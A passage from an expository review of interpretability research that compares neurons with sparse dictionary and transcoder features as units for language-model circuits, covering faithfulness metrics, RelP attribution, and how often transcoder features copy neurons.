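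The same limitation applies to the study's practical test, which tried to remove one category from a model while keeping the others. The most careful method scales each activation down in proportion to the probability that it came from the target category. Fereidouni and colleagues measured selectivity as the loss of accuracy on the target category minus the average loss on the other categories. On named entities in Gemma 2 2B, selectivity was 0.079 with the model's coordinates and 0.507 with the wider, sparser dictionary. In this model, dictionaries did better with this method in 38 of 40 comparisons.

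When the researchers simply switched off the most relevant units, dictionaries did better in only 19 of 40 cases. The dictionary gave finer control over the categories, but it did more damage to general text prediction in a second model, a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Removing a news topic through the dictionary raised that model's perplexity by 4.2, compared with 0.18 when the method acted on the model's coordinates.

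### Measuring the size of a circuit

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) argued that neurons and attention heads made poor building blocks for circuits because they are polysemantic and hard to interpret, so they built circuits from dictionary features instead. In one application, a person removed the features that seemed irrelevant to a classifier's task, and the classifier then generalised better. Their argument against neurons is about interpretability, and how interpretable a unit is doesn't determine how many such units a behaviour needs.

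Arora and colleagues took their main test, subject-verb agreement in English, from this earlier work and used it to question the case against neurons. Llama 3.1 8B should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". The four sentence templates vary in difficulty. In "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the verb has to agree with "athlete" even though "managers" is closer. For each template, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

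They measured the behaviour by m, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit, they let its units respond normally and fixed every other unit at its average activation over a dataset. Let m(M) be the result for the full model, m(C) the result with only the circuit working normally, and m(∅) the result with every unit fixed at its average. Then

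faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference for the correct verb. The second measure, completeness, swaps the roles. The circuit's units stay at their averages and everything else, written M∖C, works normally:

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Despite the name, a good circuit has a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 5 for the full model and 1 with all units at their averages. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the rest of the model gives 1.2, completeness is 0.05. The completeness test is needed because a model may have several sets of units that can each perform the task. A circuit that contains only one of these sets can be perfectly faithful, but the model will keep working when that circuit is removed.

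Trying every possible circuit is infeasible, so Arora and colleagues gave each unit an attribution score, an estimate of its effect on m, and kept the highest-scoring units. They started with integrated gradients, the usual method. It moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other, and measures at each step how sensitive m is to the activation. The unit's score is the average sensitivity times the total change in activation.

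With these scores, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. The MLP output has no privileged basis, so it serves as a rough control for whether any set of coordinates would produce small circuits when ranked by effect. The neurons' scores also had more extreme values, so a few neurons accounted for more of the total. The highest-scoring neurons came from throughout the model, while the highest-scoring output coordinates came mostly from the last two layers.

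Earlier comparisons used the MLP output as the neuron baseline. Using the hidden activations instead removed most of the gap, but the circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than those of dictionary features.

### RelP

Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by changing the attribution method. RelP, short for relevance patching, needs one pass backwards through the model, compared with ten for integrated gradients as they used it. It scores a unit v by

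(v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

Here x is the original sentence and x′ is the same sentence with the subject's number changed. The difference between the two activations shows how much the unit responds to the change. The derivative shows how much m depends on the unit.

An ordinary derivative describes only very small changes and can be very inaccurate for large ones. Swish, the gate's activation function in Llama, has its lowest point at an input of about −1.28, where its value is −0.28. The slope there is zero, so an ordinary derivative attributes nothing to the input even though the gate isn't zero. RelP treats the function as multiplication by a constant, which at this point is 0.22 because −1.28 × 0.22 is −0.28, and so attributes the whole value to the input. RelP also holds the attention weights and the scale of each normalisation layer constant.

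A gated neuron needs another correction because both of its factors depend on the same input. If the factors are 2x and 3x, the neuron computes 6x². At x = 1 its activation is 6 but its derivative is 12, so multiplying the derivative by the input gives twice the activation. RelP halves the derivative at each such product, so the credit adds up correctly as it passes back through the layers.

These changes affect only the scores. Arora and colleagues tested every circuit in the original model, so an error in RelP's approximations would lead to a worse circuit but couldn't inflate its test result. RelP's advantage over other methods may also depend on the kind of unit. On a separate benchmark, where the units were whole attention heads and MLP layers, RelP and a simpler method that also uses a single gradient both had an average error of 0.08.

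### About 200 neurons

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four templates. Reaching the same level took about as many dictionary features. RelP slightly improved results for the dictionaries trained on MLP outputs, but improved those for neurons more.

The count treats the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units. At five positions, Llama 3.1 8B has about 2.3 million such units, so the circuit contains fewer than one in ten thousand of them. In the circuits for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the high-scoring neurons at the subject are mostly in the middle layers and track whether the noun is plural. At the last word before the verb, most high-scoring neurons are in late layers and track which verb form should follow.

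Neurons still had an advantage over MLP outputs when the researchers found the circuits without the paired sentences, and when they set the units outside the circuit to zero instead of to their average. The results were similar in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the 2B model, a dictionary with 65,000 features didn't give noticeably smaller circuits than one with 16,000.

The dictionaries had one advantage in this comparison, because Arora and colleagues allowed an SAE's reconstruction error into the circuit as a separate unit if its score was high enough. This unit can add to the circuit's faithfulness even though nobody can say what it represents.

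The finding is narrower than the paper's title, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The test sentences follow fixed templates, and only one grammatical property varies. A circuit for agreement may be unusually small, because the model has to carry only one piece of information from the noun to the verb. The dictionaries for Llama all came from one published collection, with eight features for each dimension of the residual stream, and none was trained on the neurons' own activations. The measurements didn't include transcoders, which researchers now often prefer for circuits. The experiment shows that neurons can match these dictionaries on this task. A better dictionary might need fewer units, and a more complicated behaviour might need many more neurons.

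### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Arora and colleagues tested a multi-step task by asking the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin without writing down the intermediate step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had already traced how a different model answers such a question. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each write to several later layers.

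RelP assigned high scores to 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 of them with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, which matched the categories that Lindsey and colleagues had found with dictionary features.

| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Capital | 6 |
| State | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say Austin | 3 |

The researchers then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This could change the model's answer for every group except "State", and the changes fitted the groups' names. For example, when they suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model named the capital of another state.

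In a test on 50 questions of this type, scaling the activation of a single neuron from the "Say a capital" group could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions. This is good evidence that one neuron can have a consistent and understandable role in a behaviour.

The case is weaker evidence that the whole circuit is readable. The researchers picked the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and the other 234 make up 91 percent of the circuit. Even among the 23, some descriptions fit only loosely. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "Say Austin" neurons promotes words that end in "un". The match with the earlier categories is still notable, but the researchers knew those categories when they formed the groups.

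A neuron's role in a circuit can also be clearer than its description. In another experiment, Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99. For each last digit, they found a neuron whose attribution score separated sums ending in that digit from the others very well or almost perfectly. One neuron scored high almost exclusively when the sum ended in 1, but its automatic description refers to the word "and" before a list. As a check, they looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which base-10 addition doesn't need, and found none.

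This neuron's role in addition is easy to understand, but its description suggests that it also responds to ordinary text, where it may do something unrelated. A neuron can therefore be polysemantic across all text and still have one clear role in a single task. This helps explain how small circuits of neurons can exist even though neurons scored poorly in the early experiments.

The connections between neurons also make a circuit hard to read. The researchers started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for subject-verb agreement and needed about 100,000 connections to reach just over 80 percent faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and suggest grouping neurons and improving the automatic descriptions.

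### Important neurons and active neurons

More than 200 neurons can be active when a circuit contains only 200, because a neuron's attribution score depends on how much its activation changes between two sentences and how much that change affects the choice of verb. A layer with four neurons shows how this score can differ from the size of the activation. The sentences are "The parents" and "The parent", and m is the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is".

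| Neuron | Activation, "The parents" | Activation, "The parent" | Effect on m per unit of activation | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2 | −0.6 | 1.2 |

Three neurons are active on "The parents", but only one of them, B, matters for the choice of verb. Neuron A is the most active, but it responds equally to both sentences, so it can't help distinguish them. Neuron C responds differently to them but has no effect on the verb. Neuron D matters although it is off, because it would be active on the other sentence and favour "is". The number of neurons that matter to a behaviour, its causal sparsity, thus differs from L0, and either can be larger.

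The faithfulness test doesn't require the other neurons to be inactive either. Fixing neuron A at its average leaves its activation at 5, so it still contributes to the residual stream. In the main experiment, about 200 neurons could respond to the sentence while more than two million others were fixed at their averages. Later layers may not work without those constant contributions.

The two counts are also far apart in Llama 3.1 8B. At the critical sparsity that Szatkowski and colleagues measured, the model still uses about 48 percent of its neurons, or about 220,000 per token. Their experiment tests general ability, though, while the other tests a single grammatical choice. Different behaviours can depend on different small sets of neurons, and together these sets may include most of the model's neurons.

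The choice of comparison also affects which neurons seem important. The Dallas experiment had no paired sentence, so RelP measured each activation from zero. By that measure, neuron A would have a score of 5, the highest of the four. Arora and colleagues had the same problem with 12 always-active neurons, which appeared in their circuits on every dataset. They removed these neurons by hand because the neurons provided no task-specific information. Such neurons may be necessary for the model to work, but listing them doesn't explain why the model answers Austin rather than Sacramento.

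### Selecting neurons by size

An earlier experiment seemed to show that neurons were a poor choice for circuits. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced MLP layers with sparse approximations and compared neurons with transcoders. At equal sparsity, neurons were worse at reproducing the layers' outputs and preserving the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same in Gemma 3 4B. When they kept only the largest neuron activations, the squared error was greater than the variance of the MLP output, so always guessing the average output would have been more accurate.

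Arora and colleagues reply that this experiment selected neurons by the size of their activations. Ameisen and colleagues didn't report what happens if their own gradient-based method traces a circuit through neurons instead of transcoder features. The four-neuron layer shows why the selection method matters. Its contribution to m changes by 3.2 between the two sentences, and this change comes from B and D. If we keep only the two largest activations on each sentence, which are A and C on "The parents" and A and D on "The parent", the change falls to 1.2. If we instead let B and D respond and hold A and C at their averages, the change is still 3.2.

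The reply explains how both results can be correct, but it doesn't refute the earlier one. A sparse replacement for an MLP layer has to work on any text, whatever behaviour a researcher studies, whereas selecting units by attribution score starts with one behaviour and can leave out everything else the layer does. Small circuits for subject-verb agreement therefore don't show that a few neurons can replace the whole layer. Arora and colleagues also didn't measure the faithfulness of cross-layer transcoders on their own task, so the two groups haven't yet compared the same units by the same method. Shabalin and Piotrowski later found that, after a small trained correction to the layer's output, neurons preserve the model's predictions better than transcoders do but still reproduce the layer's output less accurately.

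## Dictionary features that match single neurons

Arora and colleagues found circuits of neurons about as small as circuits of dictionary features. One possible reason is that some dictionary features are copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for these copies, which they call neuron features, in 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. A transcoder can copy neurons because it is itself an MLP, as *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes, with a much wider, sparse hidden layer.

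### The two directions of a gated neuron

A transcoder feature has one encoder direction and one decoder direction. A gated neuron also has one output direction, w_down, but two input rows, w_gate and w_up. Shabalin and Piotrowski had to reduce these two rows to a single direction before comparing neurons with features.

When the gate's input g is large and positive, Swish(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to the product gu. The input direction that raises the activation fastest is then

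∇a ≈ u w_gate + g w_up

If g and u are about the same size, this direction is w_up + w_gate when u is positive and w_up − w_gate when u is negative. In about half of a neuron's largest activations, u is positive. If we count the neuron as two units, one for each sign of u, then each unit has a single input direction. The output direction is w_down for one unit and −w_down for the other.

For example, let w_gate = (1, 0) and w_up = (0, 1). The input (3, 3) gives an activation of about 8.6, and (3, −3) gives about −8.6. An input of the same length along either w_gate or w_up, such as (4.24, 0), gives zero. The neuron responds along the two diagonals, w_up + w_gate and w_up − w_gate.

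A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the directions of the same neuron. Such matches are too close to be explained by chance, since in Gemma 3 4B the best match for a random direction among all 20,480 signed neurons would have a cosine of about 0.08. They are still only partial matches, because a direction with a cosine of 0.7 to a neuron has about half of its squared length orthogonal to that neuron's direction. In most of the transcoders, the matching features form a clearly separate cluster.

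Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked whether features with matching weights are active at the same time as their neurons. For pairs in Gemma 3 4B with closely matching decoders, they used the neuron's activation to predict when the feature was on. They measured this with AUC, the probability that the neuron's activation is higher on a token with the feature on than on a token with it off, so 0.5 is chance. The median AUC was about 0.98 for encoder cosines between 0.7 and 0.85, but only 0.66 for cosines between 0.5 and 0.7. The lower group had just 15 pairs, but the result suggests that a threshold of 0.6 includes some features whose activity doesn't track their neurons' activity.

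Even a feature that matches a neuron well can be active much less often than the neuron. In layer 22 of the same model, the median neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron, counting a neuron as active when its activation is among the 32 largest on a token. The feature therefore responds to only some of the contexts that activate the neuron.

### How common neuron features are

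The table shows the percentage of neuron features in 262,144-feature transcoders for Gemma 3 models of four sizes. The single-layer results are for a layer two thirds of the way through the model and use a threshold of 0.6. The averages over half of the layers use a threshold of 0.7.

| Model | Dictionary, single layer | Activations, single layer | Dictionary, later half | Activations, later half | Activations, first half |
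|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.9 | 57.9 | 3.6 | 48 | 27 |
| 4B | 8.9 | 63.8 | 7.2 | 53 | 22 |
| 12B | 15.6 | 73.7 | 10.7 | 43 | 12 |
| 27B | 37.1 | 82.8 | 17.7 | 55 | 22 |

Neuron features make up a much larger share of activations than of the dictionary because they are active more than ten times as often as other features. Their share of the dictionary grows with model size partly because larger models have more neurons but the same dictionary width. One feature for each sign of each neuron would fill 5.3 percent of the dictionary in the 1B model and 16.4 percent in the 27B model. The 37.1 percent in the single layer is more than twice that, so some neurons there must have several matching features.

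The share of activations that comes from neuron features rises steadily with model size in the single layer, but not in the averages over the later half of the layers. Neuron features are rarer in early layers in some models but not in others. In Gemma 3 4B, they account for almost none of the activations in the first layers and more than half midway through, but in Qwen 3 1.7B, they account for 26 percent in the first half of the layers and 14 percent in the second.

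The share of activations that neuron features account for depends on how the transcoder was trained as well as on the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their own transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, about two thirds of the way through the model. With a threshold of 0.7 and around 260,000 features, neuron features accounted for about 20 percent of activations in a TopK transcoder and about 47 percent in a JumpReLU transcoder trained with different code.

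### Replacing the layer with its largest activations

If many transcoder features copy neurons, the neurons might do the transcoder's job themselves. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the k largest neuron activations on each token, with k between 32 and 128, and computed the layer's output y from those. They then trained a linear correction,

ŷ = W_recon y + b

to reduce both the reconstruction error and the change in the model's predictions. They measured the change in predictions by the KL divergence,

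KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t))

where P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities that the original and the altered model give to token t. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the altered model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04. It is zero when the predictions are identical.

With this correction, neurons did better than transcoders on predictions but not on reconstruction. Adding more trained terms reduced the reconstruction error further without improving the predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. This is plausible, because an error in a direction that later layers don't use counts in full towards the reconstruction error but doesn't affect the predictions.

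However, the test favoured the neurons. Their correction, W_recon, was trained directly on the KL divergence and has about 6.6 million weights per layer in Gemma 3 4B, while the transcoders got no such correction. The result shows that a few dozen neurons per layer carry most of the information needed for the model's predictions, but a transcoder with a similar correction might do as well or better.

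The ranking also changed with the measure. An attribution graph maps how a model's internal units affect its answer. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement score measures how much of the influence in that graph runs through identified units instead of error terms. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

### Sorting passages and detecting concepts

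An earlier study, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025), found transcoder features significantly more interpretable than SAE features. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with neurons using a sorting test. A language model saw ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then had to assign a further passage to the right unit. Neurons did as well as transcoder features only on their strongest activations.

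Neuron 5039 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B has mixed meanings. It activates strongly on words such as "red", "transparent", "visibility" and "appearing". The matching feature in a Gemma Scope transcoder has the same mixture of "red" and "transparent", so a dictionary feature can match a neuron without having a single meaning.

One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders did separate the meanings. It had a feature whose strongest activations were all on the word "red", with a decoder direction of roughly

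0.68 × neuron 5039 + 0.38 × neuron 7405

plus small contributions from two other neurons. Neuron 7405 responds to colour words. The four neurons together match the feature's decoder with a cosine of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. Here the dictionary adds something by combining neurons. But a simpler method can also separate a neuron's meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski grouped the contexts of 50 neurons by which other neurons were active, using a standard clustering algorithm. A language model told the resulting groups apart 93.3 percent of the time, against 93.7 percent for groups based on transcoder features.

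A test of specific concepts compared the best single neuron with the best single dictionary feature on each of 113 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or programming languages. Neurons had a higher average AUC in all nine comparisons. In Gemma 3 4B, the average was 0.877 for neurons and 0.849 for dictionary features. Neurons scored higher on 70 tasks, lower on 18 and tied on 25.

The tasks on which neurons did worse were consistently about detecting two-word phrases, so Shabalin and Piotrowski built a larger test from 1,500 phrases such as "social security". Half of the examples contained the phrase, a quarter had only its first word and a quarter had only its second. A unit that responded equally to every "security" would have an AUC of 0.75. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had an average AUC of 0.891 and the best transcoder feature 0.988. Eight neurons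 together reached 0.991, so the information is spread over several neurons.

A high AUC also doesn't mean a unit represents the phrase. Shabalin and Piotrowski took the best unit from the first six layers and looked at the text that activated it most. For transcoder features, this text contained the phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, compared with 0.0 percent for neurons. But the advantage depends heavily on the transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder scored 21.7 percent, an ordinary TopK transcoder 2.6 percent and neurons 0.6 percent. Neurons can also do better in a model that has more of them. In the experts of Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, they scored 20.1 percent.

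It is also possible that the model has no unit for these phrases and the transcoder made one up. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how this can happen. His toy layer computes the absolute value of each input coordinate separately:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Olah then made one particular input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear 5 percent of the time. A transcoder trained on this data learned an extra feature for that input, although the layer treats the input like any other. The extra feature made the code sparser because it could replace three others. A frequent phrase could get its own transcoder feature for the same reason. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents the phrases they tested.

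### Comparing local behaviour

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared Jacobians, because a transcoder can produce the right output by the wrong computation. A layer's Jacobian on a given token is the matrix of rates at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. A transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of d eᵀ over its active features, where d is a feature's decoder direction and e is its encoder direction. They measured agreement as the cosine between two Jacobians, each flattened into a vector.

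In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, keeping the same number of the MLP's largest neurons gave cosines 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders did.

These figures are strong evidence that neuron features account for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP's local behaviour, but weaker evidence that the other features are spurious. The MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, so a feature that copies a neuron necessarily matches one of the terms. But if a genuine feature combines m neurons equally, and these neurons' input directions are orthogonal to one another, as are their output directions, then the cosine between the feature's term and the combined Jacobian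 of the m neurons is only 1/√m, or 0.2 for 25 neurons.

Olah also warns against trying to match the Jacobian perfectly. In superposition, the neurons that represent an active feature also help to represent other things, so the Jacobian should contain many small components that a good dictionary would not reproduce. Still, differences between the two Jacobians can reveal real errors. When Olah penalised these differences during training, the spurious feature in his toy example disappeared.

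### Features that recur across seeds

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted shared features much as Paulo and Belrose did for SAEs, using the same cosine threshold of 0.7 for encoder and decoder. The table gives the results for TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

| Dictionary width | Shared features | Neuron features | Both | Neuron features as a share of shared features |
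|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 48% |

Neuron features are much more likely than other features to recur across seeds. Around nine in ten do at every width, while only about 1 percent of the other features do at a width of one million. The paper claims that only neuron features recur, but its own results contradict this, because more than half of the features that recur at a width of one million don't match a neuron.

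The JumpReLU transcoders are a clearer counterexample. At a width of 262,144, they had about 67,000 shared features and only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 shared features didn't match a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski list these unmatched features among their study's limitations and don't explain what they are.

Stable features also occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons for a dictionary to match. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on the residual stream of GPT-2. About 52 percent of the features recurred in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent recurred in at most 5 percent. Some of the stable features might match the output directions of neurons in earlier layers, but the study didn't test this. The stable share fell sharply in a GPT-2 with random weights,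 so the stability depends on something the model learned.

An unstable feature may also belong to a stable structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs lay largely in the same subspace, though their individual directions differed. They reproduced this with 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, placing 20 of the directions in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but features for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can cover a plane about equally well, so each run can learn a different set. In GPT-2, removing unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions, which suggests that what they represent matters less than what stable features represent.

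### Why transcoders copy neurons

Transcoders may copy neurons because the neurons are the model's own units of computation, or because copying them is an easy way to reduce the training error. A transcoder that copies the neurons with the largest contributions will reconstruct much of the output, whatever those neurons represent.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found direct evidence that the size of a neuron's activations matters when they trained ordinary gated MLPs to imitate one layer of Gemma 3 4B. At a threshold of 0.7, a student as wide as the original reproduced 72.6 percent of its neurons, while one a quarter as wide reproduced only 6.3 percent. Neurons with the largest mean squared activation were the most likely to be reproduced. For the narrower student, mean squared activation predicted with an AUC of 0.90 which neurons were reproduced. This doesn't rule out the other explanation, since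 a neuron may have large activations because the model relies on it.

How closely features match neurons also depends on the starting weights. In TopK transcoders, the encoders of features that didn't match neurons had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting directions, so many of them had moved little. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the active features moved far from their starting directions, whether they matched neurons or not. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started TopK encoders at the neurons' input directions, the share of features whose encoder had a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11 to 92 percent, while the unexplained variance in one comparison rose only from 19.5 to 20.9 percent. Transcoders of nearly equal quality can therefore differ greatly in how closely their features match neurons.

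Case studies give better evidence that the model uses the copied neurons. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Switching them off lowered accuracy from about 94 to 23.6 percent. In a transcoder for the same layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that wrote to the same part of the output. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6 percent, while removing only the 63 whose decoders closely matched neurons lowered it to 75.2 percent. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and they consider these features artefacts of training. But accuracy fell much further when all 87 were removed than when only the 63 were, which suggests that the 24 matter in combination with the rest.

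A model with known units allows a more controlled test. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons per layer and at most eight of them active on each token. In an automated interpretability test where guessing scores 0.5, its neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same loss. A transcoder with the correct width and sparsity recovered the neurons' output directions with an average cosine of 0.709, while an SAE trained on the layer's output reached 0.465. Transcoders can therefore find a layer's real units when these are sparse neurons, but even under ideal conditions the average cosine is barely above the 0.7 that Shabalin and Piotrowski require.

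Korznikov and colleagues also compressed one of these layers into an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons. Each new neuron mixed about 150 of the original ones, and each original neuron was spread over about 20 new ones. The meaningful units in this compressed layer are known to be the original neurons rather than the new ones. Training a transcoder on the layer would show whether the transcoder recovers the original neurons or copies the new ones that mix them.
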